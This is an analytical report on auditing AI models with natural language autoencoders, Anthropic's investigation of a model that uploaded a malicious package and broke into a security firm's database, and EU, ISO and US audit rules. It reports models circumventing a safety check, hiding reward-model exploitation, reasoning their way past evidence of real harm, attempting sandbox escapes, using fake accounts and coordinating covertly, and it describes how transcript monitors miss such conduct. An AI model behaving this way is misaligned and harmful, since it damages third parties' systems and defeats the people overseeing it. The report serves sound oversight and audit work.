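In another episode, the verbalizer made the model's conduct look better than the features alone did. After an automatic safety check blocked part of a script, the model planned a way around the check. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's texts described the plan as a legitimate way to do the task. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its plan as circumventing a check, but not as wrong.

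### Finding a hidden objective

In these episodes, the researchers had no known correct answer to check against. To measure how much NLAs help an auditor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that Marks and colleagues built in 2025 with a known hidden objective. The model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which lists 52 biases of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught the Haiku variant to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because the study lists this as a preference of reward models.

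The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA or an SAE or search the training data. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

With an NLA and no access to the training data, the agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

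Neither the NLA nor the SAE was trained on the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them. A real auditor with access to the weights could also start from such a copy. But a verbalizer whose weights contain knowledge of the Oxford study might mention it even where the activation contains little trace of it.

NLAs did less well in some other conditions. When the agent could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agent found. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to read, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know this in advance. The choice of layer matters because NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but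 not reward models.

At a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, most reports missed the objective. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 72 to 80 percent of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

### False details and more reliable themes

Many statements in NLA explanations are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the resulting statements against the text. About 64 percent of the statements about themes passed, compared with 28 percent of those about named people, places or works and 24 percent of those about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

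Repetition is a partial check on whether an explanation is accurate. The researchers compared the explanation at the last token of each text with those at the tokens just before it, and found that recurring statements were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and gives little weight to a detail that appears once. But the same verbalizer produces all the explanations, so a systematic error would recur too.

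Results for open models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the NLAs' statements contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One text gave the real name behind a stage name. The explanation got the theme right but gave three different names as the real one, all invented.

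The same explanations were still informative, because even a wrong name indicates that the passage is about somebody's name. Using only the explanation, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

Studies disagree about whether more training reduces errors. Anthropic found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and different judges, so both results may be right. Neither gives an auditor reason to expect fewer errors from a better reconstruction score.

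All these figures are for statements about the input text, which an auditor can check by reading it. Nobody has a comparable error rate for statements about what the model was doing, such as "cleanup to avoid detection", and investigators need those statements most.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal causes the problem. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it, not an account of what it does in the model. Suppose an explanation makes two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social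 class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the new claim was true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the related result that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the explanations. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth.

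Explanations could contain private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is decent evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The test would not detect a consistent swap of meanings, which could survive translation, though the warm start makes such a swap unlikely.

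Robustness tests from August 2026 show that the warm start affects how plausible an NLA's statements are. The researchers trained NLAs for the small model Qwen 2.5 7B from altered starting summaries. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the joint training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a constant sentence does not help tell activations apart. An NLA trained from deliberately false summaries explained 68 percent of the variance, almost as much as the 70 percent of a normal one, but a judge rated only 0.7 percent of its statements as plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one. The training did not remove the false text, which could evidently still carry the information needed for reconstruction.

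Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn. A language model had to choose the true account of a conversation from a set of candidates, using only the NLA's explanation. Its score was:

gain = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the reader's accuracy when the explanations are shuffled between conversations. If the floor is 50 percent and the reader is right 56 percent of the time, the gain is 12 percent. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, the gain was 12 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25 percent for Gemma 3 12B. A reader given the transcript itself gained 92 to 100 percent. The explanations helped much more when the reader had to tell which conversation an account belonged to.

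A transcript can't answer every question, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect the hint's role in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. Both models are far smaller than Opus 4.6, and their verbalizers may be less accurate. Still, the hint test is closer to an incident investigation than the other tests are, because it is about what caused an output.

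### What Anthropic's interventions answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by editing them. The reconstructor turns the original text and the edited text into two activations, and the researchers push the model in the direction of the difference:

d = R(edited text) − R(original text)

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × d / ‖d‖

α sets the strength of the push. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the other rhyming words. About half the time, the model ended its line with the new rhyme.

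This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids that problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. A push in a random direction had less effect. The result is fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

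These tests are evidence that the explanations are related to what the model computes. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words point to states that affect the output. But they note that the state in the number test could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, any of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

They make a similar objection about evaluation awareness. Anthropic's measure fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards awareness. A state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. This objection may matter less for an auditor than for a theory of what models believe. If a model has any internal state that separates tests from real use, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about how it will behave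 after release.

Šekrst and Geld propose that audit reports use separate fields for the part of an explanation that identifies an activation and the part that describes what the activation does. Reports would also include the share of the verbalizer's checkable claims that are false. A claim about what an activation does would enter the audit record only if an intervention supported it. An auditor could therefore record that a "mouse" edit changed the rhyme, but the claim that Opus 4.6 had not planned to misreport the tool's result would remain a hypothesis.

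## Investigating the Claude Mythos 5 package upload

Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate a real incident in which one of its models attacked outsiders' systems. The researchers applied several other methods to the same transcript, and the results led the company to revise an explanation it had published.

### The incident and the first explanation

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills before release. Many of these tests are *capture-the-flag* (CTF) exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In several exercises from an outside partner, Irregular, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

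During one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It had read that staff at the fictional target company would install a package of that name. Instead, 15 outside systems installed it, all probably scanners that security companies use to check new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. During the run, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

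Anthropic published the first explanation on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to this post, Mythos 5 "believed" that the package registry was part of the simulation, and the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In a much longer assessment published in September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

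### What the model wrote

The run lasted about 1,880 actions, and the researchers began by reading the reasoning the model wrote before each one. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". Just before the next action, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

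The researchers then showed the output of each action, without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, which Anthropic reports as 1 percent of all actions. It treated 72 percent as part of the simulation and ignored the question of whether the system was real in the other 27 percent. Three cases would be 1 percent of about 300 actions, not 1,880, so these percentages seem to cover only part of the run.

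Anthropic takes the difference between 79 and 1 percent as a sign that the context biased the model. It probably did, but the comparison overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the incident could ignore it. The copies also hadn't seen the instruction saying there was no internet access. That instruction was false, but a model that trusted it had some reason to read realistic details as part of a good simulation. Showing the copies the instructions but not the model's earlier reasoning would separate this reasonable inference from bias.

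The same comparison showed a smaller gap for a second model. In another exercise, an internal research model lost access to its target, got onto the internet and broke into an unrelated company's system. Before the attack, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It interpreted 31 percent of the evidence from those tests as signs of a real system, compared with 66 percent for a separate copy that saw each piece of evidence alone.

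### Questioning the model partway through

Anthropic also cut off the Mythos 5 transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and recorded the answers. One question was whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, around action 70, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. The share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

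The software condensed the earlier part of the transcript twice during the run. After the second time, the share of answers acknowledging real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40 percent, though nothing about the internet had changed. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, in 27 percent of answers compared with 13 percent ordinarily.

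When the model admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. The model may instead have had no settled belief and made up each answer from whatever was most prominent in the transcript. In either case, an investigator who asked only once could have reached almost any conclusion, depending on when and how she asked.

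### Replaying the transcript with edits

*Resampling* tests what the model does, not what it says about itself. The researchers cut off the transcript at some point, edit what comes before, let the model continue many times, and count how often it still takes the harmful action:

effect of an edit = share of replays with the action after the edit − share without the edit

This is an intervention on the input that measures a probability. The original run was only one of many ways the model could have continued. In unedited replays at action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, it acted outside the test environment only about 45 percent of the time.

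If the model acted because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it more cautious. The researchers added such evidence, including details of genuine security certificates. At action 67, this raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment hardly changed. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

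A similar experiment studied Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model wrote that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. The table shows how often each model acted against outside systems after different edits.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Replays with action |
|---|---|---:|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
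| Mythos 5 | Technical evidence that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

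Opus 4.7's stated reason predicted these results fairly well. Opus 4.7 had already said that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did make a difference. Its belief that it had permission was still poorly founded. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 always admitted that it had no permission.

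Mythos 5's stated reason did much worse. Its belief in the simulation had some effect, because the plain statement stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. But in 22 percent of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package. The results fit a model that carries on as long as it can call the environment a simulation, even if it admits that this may be wrong. Anthropic calls this willingness to continue despite possible harm *recklessness*.

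The researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 kept going partly because it had already started. They inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, in 55 percent when one more turn followed it, and in 40 percent when three more turns did.

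Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. But inserting the reminder three turns earlier also makes the model appear to have read it and ignored it three times. Mythos 5 would rarely have produced that transcript itself, since it usually stopped when it had just read the reminder. The 40 percent may therefore be partly due to the model following the bad example in the edited transcript. The researchers could check this by inserting the reminder, letting the model continue freely, and following only the replays in which it didn't stop.

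Rates from resampling also depend on what the researchers count. The experiment that produced the 45 percent above ran for five turns and counted actions outside the test environment. A separate experiment from action 67 covered only the next turn and counted whether Mythos 5 went ahead, which it did in about 77 percent of replays. Anthropic trusts comparisons between edits more than absolute rates, partly because language models did most of the grading. An auditor who reports a rate should therefore also report the starting point, the number of turns and the grader's instructions.

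### Signs of doubt in the activations

The model's activations gave some hints that it had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic found 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19 percent), the NLA's text indicated that something was real, although nothing in the model's surrounding text raised that possibility. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA's text described a real page from the payment company Stripe.

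A second tool, the *template lens* (T-lens), measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. It registered words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 percent in comparable text.

Anthropic says this evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. NLAs can invent details, the T-lens gives only scores for single words, and both are sensitive to how researchers set them up. The NLA result also lacks a comparison like the one for the T-lens. If the verbalizer wrote "real" just as often when a model was working in an actual simulation, the 19 percent would not count as evidence. Anthropic could measure this using the simulated versions of the incident it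 has since built.

Šekrst and Geld's objection applies here too, because even if "real" is an accurate reading of the activation, it might not express a belief of the model's. The payment page did come from Stripe, and the activation may have recorded only what the page looked like. None of Anthropic's tests on this transcript edited the NLA's text and steered the model in the direction of the edit, so there is no causal evidence linking the 44 readings to the decision to upload.

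The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to their questions. They counted an answer if at least three of five NLA samples each showed such signs on ten or more tokens. Of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4 percent) met this threshold. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

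In 225 answers, the internal research model wrote that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of these it continued anyway, usually by arguing that its target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation, while answers in which the model accepted that its target was real and stopped showed none. This comparison rules out a verbalizer that mentions rationalisation everywhere, but not the innocent reading, because a model that stops has no reason to justify continuing.

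Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers more than resampling or the internal readings, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. Ranking the NLA below the model's own words is understandable, given how often NLA statements are false. The case for ranking resampling lower seems weaker, because resampling doesn't require the model to know or admit why it acted. Experience may help a researcher notice an odd answer, but it doesn't measure how often the model's words are misleading, and Anthropic's first explanation went wrong because it relied on them.

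### Why Anthropic revised its account

The July post already mentioned that Mythos 5 had recognised the signs of a real network and then found reasons to dismiss them, and that the model's efforts to publish the package would probably have alerted a human participant. However, the post mistakenly treated the reason given in the transcript as the cause of the upload. In September, Anthropic said its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the first analysis.

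The later account combines recklessness with *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. They sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and about what the evidence showed.

An incident report could leave open whether the model believed it was in a simulation. It could state that technical evidence of a real network didn't reduce harmful actions in the replays, that a plain statement stopped the original upload route, and that a reminder worked best when it came last. Another auditor with access to the model could test each of these claims, but a claim about the model's belief is hard to test unless someone first says what the belief should change.

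The later account still needs its own test, because Anthropic developed it after seeing most of these results. The researchers could check it against new replays, such as ones that start from other points in the transcript or include a new kind of warning.

Resampling also weakened a second conclusion from July. Anthropic had found it encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised a real company. But when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. If each block of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time and within 300 about 82 percent. If the same reasoning carried over from one block to the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.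 The transcript, though accurate, was a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

### From one incident to a comparison of models

Once Anthropic had named biased reasoning and recklessness, it built tests for them and ran the tests on other models. Both are categories of behaviour, not internal features, and a language model scores the transcripts for them. An auditor can therefore use the categories on models whose activations she can't read, and she has no dictionary to retrain. But if she changes the scoring model or its instructions, she has to rescore last year's transcripts before comparing them with this year's.

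In one test, an AI auditor places the model in a simulated capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Another test gives the model ordinary programming tasks that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment it runs in. A third test scores biased reasoning in 12 scenarios, run five times each, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

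| Model | Severe harm in CTF test | Sandbox escape attempts | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | about 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 |

Mythos 5's two successors did better on every measure, but the measures rank the older models in different orders. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had slightly worse biased-reasoning scores than Mythos 5 but did far less harm in the CTF test. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst in all its replications, yet its own chart shows more escape attempts for the older Sonnet 4.6, at 70 percent. An auditor who tracked only biased reasoning would not have identified Mythos 5 as the most dangerous of these models.

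The CTF test also differs importantly from the incident because its environment really is simulated, so a model that believes it is in a simulation is correct, whereas in the incident that belief was a mistake. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated everything as a simulation, and in the rest it accepted that the network was real but took the people on it for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only when they said the environment was fake. Their lower rates could mean that they reason better, are less willing to act even in a simulation, or both, and Anthropic found some evidence for each explanation.

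The AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the 82 percent isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do harm in normal use. The auditor also adapts to each model, so two models don't face exactly the same test. A standards-based audit would need a fixed version of the test, or at least a fixed auditor and enough runs to show how much the rates vary.

A similar comparison has already led to a disagreement about causes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in a separate incident in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Unlike in Anthropic's incident, AISI's testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

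AISI and Anthropic analysed the incident independently. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested. Two investigators can therefore agree on a ranking but disagree about what it implies for a model in real use.

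Biased reasoning can also mislead tools that read what the model writes. When Anthropic ran its monitor for finished transcripts on the package upload, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect in the incident with the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused, and it flagged nothing without the reasoning. An auditor should run such a monitor with and without the reasoning and examine any transcript that either run flags.

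The categories let Anthropic investigate training, which it could hardly have done from one transcript. It had omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a midway snapshot with a wider set of these exercises. The average biased-reasoning score fell from 5.2 at the snapshot to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. The experiment suggests a way to reduce biased reasoning in general, but it can't show that the missing exercises caused this upload, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

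### METR's investigation

A company that explains its own model's misconduct has a stake in the explanation, as does a lender that explains why it refused a loan. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the model's words, but they would need access to the model's activations to check the NLA results.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents that Anthropic had found by September. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic promised METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its own employees to share confidential information with METR. The agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, no report from this investigation appears to be public, and METR has not publicly confirmed or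 disputed the September account.

Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for that report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a company risk report, without the access promised for the incidents. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

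METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a comparable case, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and what safeguards were active.

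METR may not be able to publish everything an outside auditor would need. In the assessment of research speed, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If similar terms apply to the incidents, readers may learn whether METR agrees with Anthropic but be unable to repeat the analysis.

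## What laws and standards ask of each kind of evidence

METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement, so Anthropic had a say in what METR may see and publish. A law or a published standard can set those terms in advance. The most detailed law so far is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Some of its duties require evidence that authorities can compare across versions and products, and others require an account of one event or decision, but none requires evidence from inside the model.

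### Documentation and monitoring in the EU

Most of these duties concern *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices, that may contain AI. The *provider* is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

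Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation covering the points in Annex IV. The two passages closest to interpretability, which Mahale quotes, require "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret the outputs. A circuit is one way to describe the general logic, but the wording doesn't require one. An account of the system's design, training objective and main inputs would probably be enough. The technical measures could be as simple as a confidence score next to each output.

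Annex IV also covers test results, the metrics used, and the changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime. These parts involve comparison, but a provider can complete them using only the system's outputs.

After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance under a monitoring plan. The original Act provided for a binding template for this plan. The amended text on EUR-Lex replaces it with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, but the plan itself remains mandatory. A common measure of drift would fit naturally in the guidance, but a provider could comply by tracking only complaints and error rates, without training a dictionary.

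Comparing versions of a system can decide whether the law applies to it at all. If a high-risk system was already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that retrains an old scoring model in 2028 will have to say whether the change was significant, and it would have less work to do if it was not. Minder and colleagues showed that one type of crosscoder can report dozens of new features after an update and another type none, so the lender could choose the tool that gives the answer it prefers. An authority should therefore ask for behavioural tests too, and it may decide that "design" has little to do with features.

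### Serious incidents and individual decisions

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

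The causal link in this rule is between the system and the harm. If an agent deletes a customer database, a log of its commands is enough to establish the link. The investigation covers why the agent did it, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method for finding out.

Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a language model, this should mean keeping the exact weights, instructions, tools and sampling settings. An investigator could still run interventions, such as deleting features, on a copy, because the original would stay intact. A company that patched the model and discarded the old version before informing the authorities could break the rule.

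The deadlines encourage providers to give early explanations, which may be wrong. Anthropic published an account of the package upload in July and took until September to revise it. A provider would do well to mark any early statement about causes as provisional.

Some incidents can be detected only by comparing cases. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial companies that already report under other EU rules must file an additional AI Act report only if fundamental rights are involved, for example when loan approvals are discriminatory. One refusal rarely proves discrimination, so the investigator has to see how the lender treated similar applicants.

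Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the applicant can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if a decision based on a high-risk system from Annex III has legal or similarly significant effects on him and he considers it harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer may be a bank without access to the internals of the model it bought. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable him to challenge the decision.

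The official comments on Regulation B require reasons that accurately describe the factors considered, but Article 86 doesn't say that the explanation must be faithful. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. The EU's data protection law grants a similar right, which the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might show to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is an intervention on the input, which requires neither a baseline nor an examination of the model's internals.

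### Dates, standards and the code of practice

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in preparing standards as one reason.

The start date of the duties on monitoring, incidents and explanations is less clear. The postponement covers only the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets requirements for them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that everything without a special date, including these three duties (Articles 72, 73 and 86), has applied since 2 August 2026. But these articles have little to apply to until the definition of a high-risk system takes effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*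 doesn't mention high-risk systems among the areas where enforcement began in August. In practice, the three duties will probably start with the high-risk rules in December 2027.

*Harmonised standards* are European standards that translate the Act's requirements into technical detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. These standards were still overdue in July 2026, and the amended Act requires the Commission to request further ones without undue delay. Until they exist, assessors have no common text specifying how much an account of a system's "general logic" must contain, or how stable it must be.

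The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, are further along. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do so. The Commission's November 2025 reporting template follows the code's Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

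Commitment 9 includes a root-cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs. This is closer to a per-case explanation of a language model than anything in the high-risk rules, but a company could write the whole analysis from transcripts.

The AI Office has stronger powers over applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to provide access to its systems, explain them, and keep the necessary data. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors. These powers are probably the best legal route to a model's internals in the EU. But they are powers to demand evidence in a particular case, and if the company has never trained a dictionary, the experts would have to start without one.

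### Two ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI, and certification bodies can certify a company against it. The company has to decide what to monitor and how, run internal audits, and look for the causes when something fails to meet the requirements. It therefore needs both comparisons and explanations of single cases, but it chooses the methods. A certificate is evidence that the company has a procedure for investigating incidents, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is right.

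ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes what people may want from an explanation and which methods can provide it, and it distinguishes a rationale from a justification. But it sets no pass mark, so an auditor can't use it to fail an explanation for being unstable or unfaithful.

The two would be more useful together. A company could require in its management system that every incident account give a rationale in TS 6254's sense (the actual causes) and support it with an intervention. An auditor could then hold the company to that rule, because an organisation's own policies can serve as audit criteria.

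### Voluntary audits in the United States

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and agree on minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

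The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Without criteria, the auditors can give opinions but can't carry out a standards-based audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The point is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

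Desai says the auditors are meant to assess whether the companies' controls work. They can do much of this without examining a model's internals, for instance by checking whether a monitor catches planted misbehaviour. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government is considering making the framework binding. Even then, evidence from inside the model would be optional unless the control standards required it.

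US banks have had a more developed tradition of checking models. In 2011, regulators issued SR 11-7, a guidance letter that called for banks to examine whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with what happened, and have competent people challenge it. In April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that leaves out generative AI. The new guidance still covers a bank that explains refusals with a conventional scoring model, but it provides no standard of evidence for a bank that uses a language model for the same purpose.

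### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

Under ISO's auditing guidelines, independent auditors should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Measurement science divides this consistency into parts that an auditor can test separately.

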